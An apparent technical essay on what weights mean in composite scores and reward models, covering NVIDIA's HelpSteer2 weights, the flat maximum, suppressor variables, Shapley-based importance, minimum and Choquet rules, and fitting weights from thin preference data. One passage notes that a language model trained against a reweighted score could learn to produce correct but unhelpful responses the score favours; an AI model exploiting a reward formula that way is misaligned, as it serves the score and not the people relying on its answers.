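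In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) propose using such corrected weights routinely. They simulated five indicators and gave two of them twice the weight of the other three, so that each of the two should have four times the squared correlation with the total that each of the others has. An ordinary weighted sum came close to this ratio only when all the correlations between indicators were similar. The corrected sum achieved it in every simulated population. Beauducel and Kock see little justification for letting chance features of the data alter weights chosen on principle, and they suggest the method for investment funds that track an index.

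For standardized attributes, their formula is the same as that of Paruolo and colleagues, so it can also produce negative weights. A country could then lose points by improving its schools. The method also assumes that the chosen weights were meant as shares of influence. A dean who chose equal weights because a standard deviation of teaching is worth as much as one of research already has the right formula, and correcting the weights would make it wrong.

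### The HelpSteer2 score

NVIDIA's 2024 HelpSteer2 score shows the same effects in a reward model. Wang and colleagues chose its weights based on RewardBench results, and the table shows those weights applied to the human ratings in the dataset.

| Attribute | Weight | Standard deviation | Nominal share | Effective weight | Squared correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 34% | 41% | 0.95 |
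| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 42% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 24% | 9% | 0.37 |

Coherence has almost a quarter of the total weight but accounts for only 9% of the variance. Its ratings vary half as much as those of the other attributes, and the large covariance between helpfulness and correctness (correlation 0.943) adds only to the shares of those two attributes.

The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between correctness and coherence. This guess matters little, because the correlations of helpfulness with the other two attributes restrict the missing one to between about 0.18 and 0.76, and the effective weight of coherence stays between 7% and 11% over that range. A larger uncertainty is that NVIDIA applied the score to a model's predicted ratings of newly generated responses, and the spread of those ratings may differ from that of the human ratings.

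If a developer wants each attribute's squared correlation with the score to be proportional to its nominal weight, Beauducel and Kock's formula gives standardized weights of −0.46 for helpfulness, 1.26 for correctness and 0.35 for coherence. The weight for helpfulness is negative because its squared correlation with the score has to be 81% of that for correctness, and it would be 89% even if the score consisted of correctness alone. The score would therefore have to penalize helpfulness, which nobody would want in a reward model.

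### Exchanging weight between near-duplicates

Suppose a developer moves the entire 0.65 weight on helpfulness to correctness, raising the weight on correctness to 1.45. Under the same assumptions, the new score has a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. If the ratings were normally distributed, the two scores would put about 96% of randomly chosen pairs of responses in the same order, and most of the remaining pairs would have nearly equal scores. Moving all of the weight from correctness to helpfulness instead gives a correlation of 0.985.

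Many different sets of weights near the best one predict almost equally well, an effect decision researchers call the flat maximum. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the statistician Howard Wainer concluded from this that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones when the attributes are positively correlated and each is scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome.

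For anyone who reads the weights, the flat maximum means that the division between near-duplicates is close to arbitrary. A few unusual responses in the data can decide it, or the rule by which a regularization penalty shares weight among duplicates. The weights that NVIDIA found for two reward models, both trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, may be an example. With all five attributes in use, the search on RewardBench gave these results:

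| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the documentation for the larger model, recommends the second set to users who want a single score. The weight on helpfulness is less than half as large as in the first set, while the other weights are similar. The two models make different predictions, so their best weights may differ, but a flat maximum could produce the gap even if they don't. In the human ratings, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness has a correlation of 0.998 with 0.3 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness. The smaller weight therefore does not establish that helpfulness is half as important in the larger model.

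NVIDIA's researchers soon found that they did not need the weighted sum. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict all five ratings and another to predict helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the second 93.0. This is not a pure test of the flat maximum, because they retrained the network instead of changing only the weights, but it fits the idea that a helpfulness rating already contains most of the information the correctness rating would add.

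The plateau lasts only as long as the attributes stay correlated. Suppose one response is true but beside the point, with correctness 4 and helpfulness 1, and another, equally coherent, has 3 on both. Under the original weights, the second response scores higher, 4.35 to 3.85. If the helpfulness weight is moved to correctness, the first scores higher, 5.8 to 4.35. Responses like the first are rare in the HelpSteer2 data, but a language model trained against the score could learn to produce them.

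### Attributes missing from the fit

A fitted weight also absorbs the effects of attributes that the analyst left out. In a regression on ratings, the rule is

fitted weight = own weight + (weight of the missing attribute × its change per unit of the included one)

The change here is the one that occurs while the other included attributes stay the same. In the running example, suppose the judge really gives length only 0.001 per word, but also gives 1.5 per point for worked-out reasoning, which the team did not measure. If each extra 100 words comes with 0.2 more points of reasoning at the same level of correctness, the fitted weight on length is 0.001 + 1.5 × 0.002 = 0.004. Three quarters of the apparent taste for length is a taste for reasoning. The same 0.004 would appear if the judge disliked extra words, at −0.001 each, and gave 2.5 per point for reasoning, so even the sign of a fitted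 weight can be wrong. (In a logistic fit the rule is only approximate, since leaving out an attribute also adds noise and so shrinks all the weights.)

The weight on correctness would shift too if, among answers of the same length, the more correct ones contained more reasoning. An attribute unrelated to the missing one keeps its weight in the regression, however important the missing one is.

Wang and colleagues suspect that reward models trained on simple choices make this kind of mistake by treating length as quality, because longer responses tend to be more helpful. They argue that training a model to predict verbosity as a separate rating helps it distinguish the two. Their data also reduce the opportunity for this mistake, because the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness is 0.08, down from 0.20 in the older HelpSteer ratings.

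### Suppressors

If an analyst includes every available attribute to avoid this problem, an attribute unrelated to what the judge wants can receive a large weight.

Suppose experts rate answers purely on correctness. An automated grader measures correctness but adds a full point whenever an answer sounds confident, even though tone is unrelated to correctness. A regression of the experts' ratings on the grader's score and confident tone gives the score a weight of 1 and the tone a weight of −1. The −1 only cancels the point that the grader adds for confidence. The experts are indifferent to confident tone, but reading the weights as priorities would suggest that they dislike it as strongly as they value correctness.

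Statisticians call such an attribute a suppressor. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to subtract an age-related baseline. Age then gets a weight, although age alone does not help predict the disease. The neuroscientist Stefan Haufe and colleagues made the problem widely known among people who interpret linear models. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) builds on their two-feature example, in which the weights are also 1 and −1. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes, weights of equal size suggest equal contributions, even though the second feature contains only the disturbance.

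*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as correctness and tone both influence the grader's score. Correctness and tone are unrelated across all answers, but they become related among answers with the same score. If two answers both get a 3 and only one sounds confident, the confident one is probably less correct, because its tone accounts for part of its score. A regression makes the same comparison when it holds the score constant.

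Whether a suppressor is important depends on what "important" means. If the standard deviation of true correctness is 0.5, dropping tone from the regression cuts R² from 1 to 0.5 and halves the weight on the grader's score. Tone is therefore very useful for prediction, even though it has no effect on the experts.

Verbosity may be a suppressor in the five-attribute HelpSteer2 scores. Its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06, but its weight for the smaller model is −0.4. If the predicted ratings of complexity partly reflect length, for example, a negative weight on verbosity would remove that part. But the search maximized accuracy on RewardBench, not agreement with the helpfulness ratings, and RewardBench may favor short responses. Its safety section rewards refusals of unsafe requests, which are often short. The weight alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

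Checking each attribute's correlation with the judge's ratings separately would clear up the example of the confident answers, but *cc-Shapley* warns that this is insufficient, because two attributes can be informative together when neither is informative alone.

### Averaging over all orders of entry

Statisticians can divide R² among correlated attributes by adding them to a model one at a time, recording how much each one raises R², and averaging each attribute's increases over every possible order.

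In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, correctness explains 68% of the variance in scores if it enters first, and length adds the remaining 32%. If length enters first, it explains 82% and correctness adds 18%. The averages are 43% for correctness and 57% for length. With p attributes, the share of attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S with i) − R²(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other attributes, and |S| is the number of attributes in the set.

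Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, describe how researchers in several fields discovered this method independently. It first appeared in a 1980 textbook, and later under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. In 1992 John Stufken pointed out that it was the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. (Analysts also use the Shapley value to explain single scores, which is a different calculation.)

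The Shapley shares are never negative, and they add up to the R² of the full model. They also avoid a problem with measuring importance by the accuracy lost when an attribute is dropped. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that this loss equals the squared weight times the part of the attribute's variance that cannot be predicted from the others. The loss is therefore close to zero for each of two near-duplicates. In the HelpSteer2 score, dropping any one of the three attributes loses at most 3% of the variance, which makes them all look dispensable. The Shapley shares seem more sensible, at 42.6% for helpfulness, 43.7% for correctness and 13.7% for coherence. However, they differ from the effective weights of 41%, 50% and 9%, even though both methods divide the same variance of the same score.

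Computing time limits the method, because p attributes require 2^p − 1 models. Ten attributes require 1,023 models, and the 89 rubric items that Gaebler and colleagues used would require about 6 × 10²⁶. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2026) examines faster substitutes. The most popular, relative weights, makes the attributes look more equally important than they are when a single common factor dominates them. An older one systematically favors some attributes regardless of the outcome data, typically those that the others predict best. Chang and Chen correct the older method, and in their simulations the corrected version often beats relative weights where those do badly.

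The shares also depend on the measure of fit, and logistic models have no single agreed equivalent of R². Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a measure that runs from 0 to 1, as R² does, and is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the data. Some software instead splits the raw log-likelihood among the attributes. Those shares rank the attributes correctly for that measure but do not add up to the full model's value, because the log-likelihood of a model without attributes is usually not zero.

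Averaging over orders still gives suppressors a share of the variance. In the confident-answers example, tone adds nothing to R² if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 25%.

An attribute can get a share of the variance even when it is not in the formula. If a score consisted of helpfulness alone, correctness would explain 89% of its variance when it entered first and nothing when it entered second, for a share of 44%. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that researchers call this "Shapley's joke". Such a share violates the exclusion property, which requires an attribute with zero weight to have zero importance, and the paper proposes an alternative that satisfies it. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) also treats the behavior as undesirable. It is clearly undesirable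 for someone who wants to know what the formula rewards, since a language model could become more correct without scoring higher. But a share of 44% is defensible for someone who only wants to predict which responses will score well, because correctness ratings would predict scores almost as well as helpfulness ratings.

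## Weights under minimum and maximum rules

Under an additive objective, a dangerous answer can win by being correct and long enough, unless the weight on safety is very large. Some objectives prevent this by scoring each option on its worst attribute alone. Weights in these objectives have a different meaning than in additive ones, and a judge's choices often contain little information about them.

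### Scoring by the worst or the best attribute

Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, use this form of the weighted minimum:

U(x) = min(x₁/w₁, x₂/w₂, …, xₙ/wₙ)

The attribute with the lowest ratio of level to weight is the binding attribute, and it alone sets the score. A small improvement in any other attribute leaves the score unchanged, so the ratio of two weights is no longer a trade-off rate. Instead, it shows which levels count as equally good, and a larger weight sets a stricter standard. For example, with a weight of 4 on correctness and 5 on safety, a correctness level of 4 is as good as a safety level of 5.

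The weighted maximum, max(w₁x₁, …, wₙxₙ), scores an option by its highest weighted attribute value and suits cases where one great strength is enough. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, describes "veto" attributes, where a low level forces a low overall score, and "favour" attributes, where a high level guarantees a high one. Every attribute is a veto under an unweighted minimum and a favour under an unweighted maximum.

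The Chebyshev rule applies the same idea to shortfalls from an ideal. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, write it for costs, where lower is better:

minimize max λᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ*)

Here fᵢ is the cost on attribute i, zᵢ* is an ideal level at or slightly below the lowest achievable cost, and λᵢ is the weight. The best option is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

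Rules of this kind can select options that no weighted sum would. Suppose three answers have levels of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) on two attributes. If the weights add up to 1, the third answer always has a weighted sum of 4, while at least one of the others has 5 or more. A minimum rule with equal weights selects the third answer. Lin and colleagues give the general result that some set of Chebyshev weights makes an option best if and only if no other option beats it on every attribute.

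The minimum also produces ties. With both weights equal to 1, (4, 9) and (4, 5) both score 4, although the first is clearly better. The augmented form breaks such ties with a small additive term:

U(x) = min(xᵢ/wᵢ) + ρ Σ xᵢ/wᵢ

With ρ = 0.01, the two options score 4.13 and 4.09. A larger weight now makes the attribute more likely to bind but reduces what each unit of the attribute adds to the sum, and these effects are hard to reconcile as "importance".

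### The direction of a weight

A larger weight makes an attribute more likely to bind in min(xᵢ/wᵢ) and less likely to bind in min(wᵢxᵢ). If an answer scores 4 on correctness and 6 on safety, correctness binds when both weights are 1. Doubling the weight on safety in min(xᵢ/wᵢ) lowers the safety term to 6/2 = 3, so safety binds instead. In min(wᵢxᵢ), the same change raises the safety term to 12, and correctness still binds. Safety would bind there only if its weight were less than two thirds of the weight on correctness.

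| Rule, for positive levels | An attribute with a larger weight is |
|---|---|
| min(xᵢ/wᵢ) | More likely to bind |
| min(wᵢxᵢ) | Less likely to bind |
| max(wᵢxᵢ) | More likely to bind |
| max λᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ*), for costs | More likely to bind |

The effect of a larger weight can even reverse within a single formula. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, study functions built around min wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is a reference point, the level the judge aspires to. A larger weight makes an attribute more likely to bind when the option falls short of the reference point on that attribute, because the difference is negative, and less likely to bind when the option exceeds it.

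### Four options and an open weight

Suppose the team now grades correctness and safety from 0 to 10, and the judge follows min(correctness/w₁, safety/w₂). Only the ratio w₂/w₁ affects the ranking. The judge sees three answers, with correctness first:

A = (2, 9), B = (3, 8), C = (4, 9)

The judge ranks them C, B, A. When the ratio of the safety weight to the correctness weight is at most 2.25, correctness binds in all three, and the scores are 4/w₁, 3/w₁ and 2/w₁. Raising the safety weight from 0.01 to 2 times the correctness weight would therefore change no score. Above 2.25 safety binds in C, and above 2.67 it also binds in B, but the order stays C, B, A until the ratio reaches 4.

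Unlike in the earlier example of harmless answers, safety does vary here, between 8 and 9, but it is never the worst attribute.

The judge then prefers a fourth answer, D = (6, 6), to C. For ratios between 1 and 2.25, D scores 6/w₂ and C scores 4/w₁, so D wins only if the ratio is below 1.5. D always wins below 1, where correctness determines both scores, and C always wins above 2.25, where safety determines them. The ratio must therefore be below 1.5, but it could still be 1.4 or 0.01.

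The same argument works for any number of attributes. Suppose attribute j never binds, so that xⱼ/wⱼ is greater than the score U(x) for every option x. Lowering wⱼ makes xⱼ/wⱼ larger, so no score changes. Raising wⱼ also has no effect until it reaches the smallest value of xⱼ/U(x) among the options. Comparisons of such options can therefore give only an upper bound on wⱼ, however many the team collects. If the score is min(wᵢxᵢ) instead, they can give only a lower bound.

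Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can hide this problem. If the fit also fixes how noisy the judge's choices are, choices between A and B can determine w₁. The software will then report 1 − w₁ as the weight on safety, although that number comes from that requirement and not from the judge's choices.

The problem is also hard to see in gradient training, which adjusts each weight according to its effect on the fit, but for a different reason. A small change in the weight of a non-binding attribute doesn't affect the fit, so the gradient for that weight is zero. If the weight on safety starts at 1 and correctness binds in every answer throughout training, the safety weight will still be exactly 1 at the end. A regularization penalty could move it, but that change would again not be based on any evidence from the judge.

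### Comparisons that identify the weights

To find the ratio, the team needs pairs in which correctness determines one answer's score, safety determines the other's, and the two scores are close to a tie. It can keep C = (4, 9) and compare it with answers that have correctness 9 and different levels of safety, s. The ratio is s/4 at the value of s where the judge is indifferent.

Suppose the true ratio is 1.25 and the team already knows it is below 1.5. The judge prefers C to (9, 3), so the ratio is above 0.75. The judge also prefers C to (9, 4.5), which raises the lower bound to 1.125. Then the judge prefers (9, 5.25) to C, which lowers the upper bound to 1.3125. Each choice halves the remaining interval. If the choices are noisy, the team has to repeat each comparison, but these pairs still contain the information it needs.

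The team should also test whether the ratio holds at other levels. If it is 1.25 throughout, a correctness score of 2 should match a safety score of 2.5, and a correctness score of 6 should match a safety score of 7.5. If these matches fail, one or both scales may be curved, or the judge may not be using a minimum rule.

Ozaki and colleagues also ask the judge which attribute of an option most needs to improve, a question they call an improvement request. Under a minimum rule, the answer is the binding attribute. If the judge says that D = (6, 6) most needs better safety, the ratio must be above 1. Together with the judge's preference for D over C, this answer puts the ratio between 1 and 1.5.

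They tested both kinds of question on simulated judges, using an algorithm that picks the questions expected to be most informative. This recovered the weights faster than asking random questions. With ten attributes, the error fell to about 0.1 after a few tens of rounds, each consisting of one comparison and one improvement request. This error is the distance between the true and estimated sets of weights. If it were spread evenly, each weight would be off by about 0.03, when the average weight is 0.1. That was accurate enough for their purpose of guiding a search for the judge's favorite option, but it is too rough to rank attributes with similar weights. The simulated judges also followed the fitted formula apart from some noise, and real judges may not.

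### One ranking and several sets of weights

Barbati and Greco infer both the weights and the reference point from a judge's ranking. Their function combines a minimum with a weighted sum:

U(x) = (1 − ρ) min wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

In Barbati and Greco's example, each option is a set of items that fits within a budget, and each option has three attributes. A simulated judge ranks four options. With ρ set to 0.3, Barbati and Greco found three sets of weights that reproduce the ranking without error.

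| Method of selection | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Options in which attribute 2 binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution from the software | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0 of 4 |
| Widest gaps between the scores | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3 of 4 |
| Most balanced weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 2 of 4 |

Each solution gives the largest weight to a different attribute, though the margin is small in the last. Additive models can have the same problem when data are scarce, but here the binding attribute also differs between solutions. The ranking doesn't show whether the judge uses a minimum. Barbati and Greco tried values of ρ from 0.05 to 1 and found an errorless fit for each, including ρ = 1, where the function is a plain weighted sum. The judge actually raised the three attributes to the powers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and multiplied the results, which is neither a minimum nor a weighted sum. Barbati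 and Greco therefore describe their weights as one model compatible with the ranking.

The function includes a reference point because the zero of each scale matters under a minimum rule. In the four-answer example, with w₁ = 1 and a ratio of 1.4, D beats C by 4.3 to 4. If the team scored correctness from 1 to 11 and kept the weights, C would win by 5 to 4.3. In an additive objective, the extra point would raise every answer's total by the same amount, so the ranking would not change.

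A ranking cannot fully determine the reference point either. Adding the same constant k to every wᵢrᵢ lowers every term in the minimum by k, so every score falls by k. With the balanced weights, reference points of (1.7, 1.3, 0) and (25, 24.6, 22.2) therefore produce the same ranking. All four options are above the first point on every attribute, but almost entirely below the second. Raising an attribute's weight while holding the reference point fixed usually makes that attribute less likely to bind with the first point and more likely to bind with the second. If an attribute has zero weight, its reference level does not affect the ranking.

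The method can still find good options. Barbati and Greco used the balanced weights to search the remaining feasible sets, and the best set they found was also the best of all 584 under the judge's true rule. This is one small example, but it fits the earlier evidence that people can make good choices with unreliable weights.

### Ordered weighted averages

An ordered weighted average lies between the minimum and the maximum. It sorts an option's attribute levels from best to worst and gives each rank a fixed weight. Putting all the weight on the last rank gives the minimum, putting it all on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean.

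Renaud, Camargo and colleagues (2024), in *Nouvelle méthode d'identification paramétrique d'un modèle de préférence*, applied this rule to 47 cheeses from a producer in eastern France. One cheese scored 0.465 for appearance, 0.705 for smell, 0.700 for texture and 0.946 for taste. With rank weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, its score is

0.4 × 0.946 + 0.3 × 0.705 + 0.15 × 0.700 + 0.15 × 0.465 = 0.765

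The 0.4 applies to taste here because taste is this cheese's best attribute. The rule treats all four attributes alike, so taste has no weight of its own. Attributes can still differ in how often they get the largest weight. Appearance was the best attribute of 22 cheeses, while smell was the best of only seven.

The company's decision maker did not want to spend time marking cheeses, so Renaud and colleagues simulated a judge with these rank weights and added random errors of three sizes to the marks. They then tried to recover the weights from eight samples of five cheeses, using either the marks or only the order of the cheeses.

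| Data | Best rank | Second | Third | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sample 1, marks, small errors | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Sample 3, marks, medium errors | 2.08 | 2.70 | −3.50 | −0.28 |
| Sample 3, order only, medium errors | 6.85 | 9.01 | −13.22 | −1.65 |
| Sample 7, marks, medium errors | −2.65 | 3.32 | −1.01 | 1.34 |
| Selected sample, marks, small errors | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
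| Selected sample, order only | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The marks gave 24 sets of weights, and only six had no negative weights. Only Sample 1 avoided negative weights at every error size, but its weight for the second rank was 0.06 instead of 0.30 when the errors were small. The small samples are probably the main cause. The fit has five unknowns, so with five cheeses it reproduces the marks exactly, including their errors. If the cheeses in a sample also have similar patterns of levels, small errors in the marks cause very large errors in the weights.

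The "selected sample" contains the five cheeses that Renaud and colleagues picked using D-optimality, a method from experimental design that minimizes the joint uncertainty of the estimates. With marks, the typical error per weight was 0.03 to 0.09, down from 0.13 to 0.18 for sample 1. With only the order, the error was 0.19, no better than before. This may be because the method for ranked data falsely assumes equal gaps between successive cheeses, and choosing a better sample does not correct that.

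Renaud and colleagues also fitted an additive model with one weight per attribute. Tested on 28 cheeses, it predicted the marks better than the fitted ordered average at two of the three error sizes, even though the judge used an ordered average. In one of these additive fits, smell had a weight of 0.30 and appearance 0.19. The judge had no preference between the attributes, so the larger weight on smell does not mean that the judge cared more about it.

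### The Choquet integral

The minimum, the maximum, ordered weighted averages and weighted sums are all special cases of the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of attributes. Together these weights are called a capacity. If all levels run from 0 to 1, the weight of a group is the score of an option with 1 on every attribute in the group and 0 on the rest.

For example, suppose the weight is 1 for all three attributes together, 0.8 for correctness and safety, 0.1 for clarity with either of the others, and 0 for any attribute alone. An answer scores 0.9 on correctness, 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on clarity. All three scores reach 0.2, which contributes 0.2 × 1. Correctness and safety both reach 0.6, which adds (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.8. Only correctness reaches 0.9, which adds (0.9 − 0.6) × 0. The total is 0.52.

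The attributes can matter even though each alone has a weight of 0. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) explains that an attribute's importance also depends on what it adds to every group it could join. The usual index averages these additions with the Shapley value, applied here to the capacity instead of R². It gives 0.45 for correctness, 0.45 for safety and 0.10 for clarity.

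With two attributes, the minimum, the maximum and the mean all give each attribute an importance of 0.5, so this index alone doesn't describe the rule. A second index, for interaction, distinguishes them. It is 1 for the minimum, where a high level on one attribute doesn't help without a high level on the other; −1 for the maximum, where a high level on either is enough; and 0 for the mean.

For models outside the Choquet family, *Axiomatization of an importance index for $k$-ary games* (2017) proposes measuring an attribute's importance by the average change in the score when the attribute rises by one unit. This measure is easy to understand, but it again makes importance depend on the size of a unit.

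A capacity is hard to estimate because it contains so many numbers, 1,022 of them for ten attributes. Analysts often allow interactions only between pairs of attributes, which reduces this to 54. In that case, according to *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020), the importance and interaction indices determine the whole capacity. But the data may still contain little information about some groups of attributes. The weight of a pair affects an option's score only if those two attributes are its two best. Smell and texture were the two best attributes for only two of Renaud and colleagues' 47 cheeses. They gave up on estimating the full 16-parameter model and fitted a version with six parameters.

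Timonin shows that an analyst who has to learn both the capacity and the scale of each attribute may be unable to determine the capacity, even with unlimited data, if the choices show too little interaction between the attributes. Without any interaction, the model is additive, so its weights again depend on how the analyst scales the attributes. Timonin writes that conclusions from importance indices then "become meaningless".

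Analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming a common scale. Timonin's example is a study of TripAdvisor hotel reviews that used a Choquet integral to find out what mattered to groups such as American businessmen. The study treated four stars for location as equal to four stars for price. Reviewers may use stars that way, but Timonin sees no real evidence that they do. If they don't, the study's importance indices partly reflect how reviewers use stars for each attribute.

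### Smooth approximations to the minimum

A minimum is awkward to optimize because the gradient jumps whenever a different attribute starts to bind. Lin and colleagues replace it with a smooth function. For the minimum in the four-answer example, the equivalent is

U(x) = −μ log(e^(−x₁/(w₁μ)) + e^(−x₂/(w₂μ)))

The positive number μ controls the smoothing. With m attributes, the smoothed result is never more than μ log m below the true minimum. In training, getting ten times closer to the optimum can take a hundred times as many steps with the exact rule, but only about ten times as many with the smooth one.

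Every attribute now affects the score, in proportions that depend on μ. For answer C = (4, 9) with both weights equal to 1, the proportions are as follows.

| μ | Score of C | Correctness's share of the gradient | Safety's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 3.99 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.43 | 73% | 27% |

In principle, the team could now estimate the weight on safety from answers in which safety is never the worst attribute. But at μ = 1, safety has only 0.7% of the influence it would have if it alone set the score. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that influence, so the team would need roughly 20,000 times as many as in that case. The small additive term in the augmented rule has the same limitation.

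More smoothing makes the weight easier to estimate but also changes the rule. At μ = 5, C beats an answer with levels of (5, 5) by 2.4 to 1.5, because its high safety makes up for its lower correctness. Under the true minimum, (5, 5) wins by 5 to 4. The fitted weights therefore depend on μ, which the developer often sets by hand.

A weight's influence can also change during training. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, train robots to search an area while avoiding exposure. They found a fixed μ hard to set. If μ is too small, nearly all the gradient comes from the worst objective, and if it is too large, the rule turns into a weighted sum. Their algorithm lowers μ during training and raises it again when the objectives' gradients conflict. It also rescales each objective by the lowest and highest returns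 seen so far. The same nominal weight can therefore apply to a different range late in training than at the start, and produce a different share of the gradient.

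## Regularization and thin data

Under a minimum rule, a judge's choices can be consistent with any value of a weight within an interval. The same happens in an additive objective when the team has only a few of the judge's choices to fit. Fitting software still returns one number per attribute, but that number then depends heavily on settings unrelated to the judge.

### The weights that survive a few choices

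Suppose the team in the running example has to start again, knowing nothing about the judge's weight on a point of correctness, w_c, or on a hundred words of length, w_L. The judge first prefers an answer with correctness 3 and 200 words to one with correctness 2 and 400 words. If the judge makes no errors, the first answer must have the higher score, so

w_c − 2w_L > 0

On a graph with axes w_c and w_L, every pair of weights is a point, and w_c = 2w_L is a line through the origin. The choice rules out all the points on one side of the line, which is half the plane.

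The judge then prefers an answer with correctness 2 and 600 words to one with correctness 3 and 100 words, so 5w_L > w_c. This rules out the points on one side of a second line through the origin. The points consistent with both choices form a wedge, in which the trade-off rate ranges from 200 to 500 words per point of correctness. A point's distance from the origin doesn't matter, since doubling both weights changes no choice.

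*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes the same geometry for any number of attributes. Each choice rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the method returns the whole region that remains.

In the example, the region is too wide to show which attribute has the larger swing weight. Over the ranges of the larger pool (4 points and 1,000 words), the swing in correctness is worth between 0.8 and 2 times as much as the swing in length. The two swings are worth the same if one point of correctness is worth 250 words, so the team should next ask the judge to compare an answer with correctness 3 and 200 words with one that has correctness 2 and 450 words. Many other questions would add no information. For instance, the first choice already implies that the judge would not give up a point of correctness for 100 extra words.

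Well-chosen questions quickly shrink the region of possible weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare outcomes of heart transplant policies on six attributes, such as life years gained and miles traveled per donor heart. Their algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. It needed about 40 comparisons per person (range 17 to 74) to reach a tolerance of 0.05. In simulations with six attributes, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target.

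The tolerance is the distance between the estimated and true weights after scaling each set so that its squares add up to 1. It is easily small enough to separate life years from miles (average weights of 0.37 and 0.04), but not to rank the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups (0.09 and 0.10). The guarantee also assumes error-free answers and a linear formula. When Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more questions, the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those where the person found the options too close to call.

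### Robust ordinal regression

Decision analysts have a method, now called robust ordinal regression, that considers every value function compatible with a person's comparisons. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, object that when many functions fit, the choice of one is either arbitrary or left to the person, who seldom knows how to choose. Their method instead reports two relations between options. Option A is *necessarily* at least as good as B if every compatible function scores A at least as high as B, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does.

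The judge's two choices imply that an answer with correctness 3 and 300 words is better than one with correctness 2 and 400 words, because 100 extra words cannot make up for the lost point. The choices don't settle whether an answer with correctness 3 and 200 words is better than one with correctness 2 and 500 words, because that trade-off, 300 words per point, is inside the wedge.

Greco and colleagues also let each attribute's value function take any shape, as long as it never decreases, which makes the region larger. An answer with correctness 4 and 300 words necessarily beats one with correctness 3 and 400 words if the functions are linear, but not if they can curve. The judge has shown only what the step from 2 to 3 is worth, so the step from 3 to 4 could be worth almost nothing.

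Before the judge makes any comparisons, the only necessary preferences are for options that are at least as good as the alternative on every attribute. Each informative comparison then adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. An analyst can show the necessary ranking to the judge, who can correct any part they disagree with. If the judge's comparisons contradict each other, there may be no function compatible with all of them. The analyst can then either ask the judge to reconsider or accept functions that nearly reproduce the comparisons.

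### How a fit picks one point

An ordinary fit returns a single point, and with thin data it usually needs a penalty on large weights to do so sensibly. It minimizes

misfit + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + (λ₂/2)(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The misfit is half the sum of squared errors for ratings and minus the log-likelihood for choices. *Ridge* regression uses only the squared penalty (λ₁ = 0), and the *lasso* uses only the absolute one (λ₂ = 0). The *elastic net*, which Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, uses both. All three pull weights toward zero, but only the lasso and the elastic net set some to exactly zero. A penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are probably small. For ridge, that prior is a normal distribution centered on zero.

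The next table shows a logistic fit with a ridge penalty to the judge's two choices, with length in hundreds of words.

| Ridge penalty λ₂ | Fitted trade-off rate, words per point |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 276 |
| Approaching 0 | 350 |

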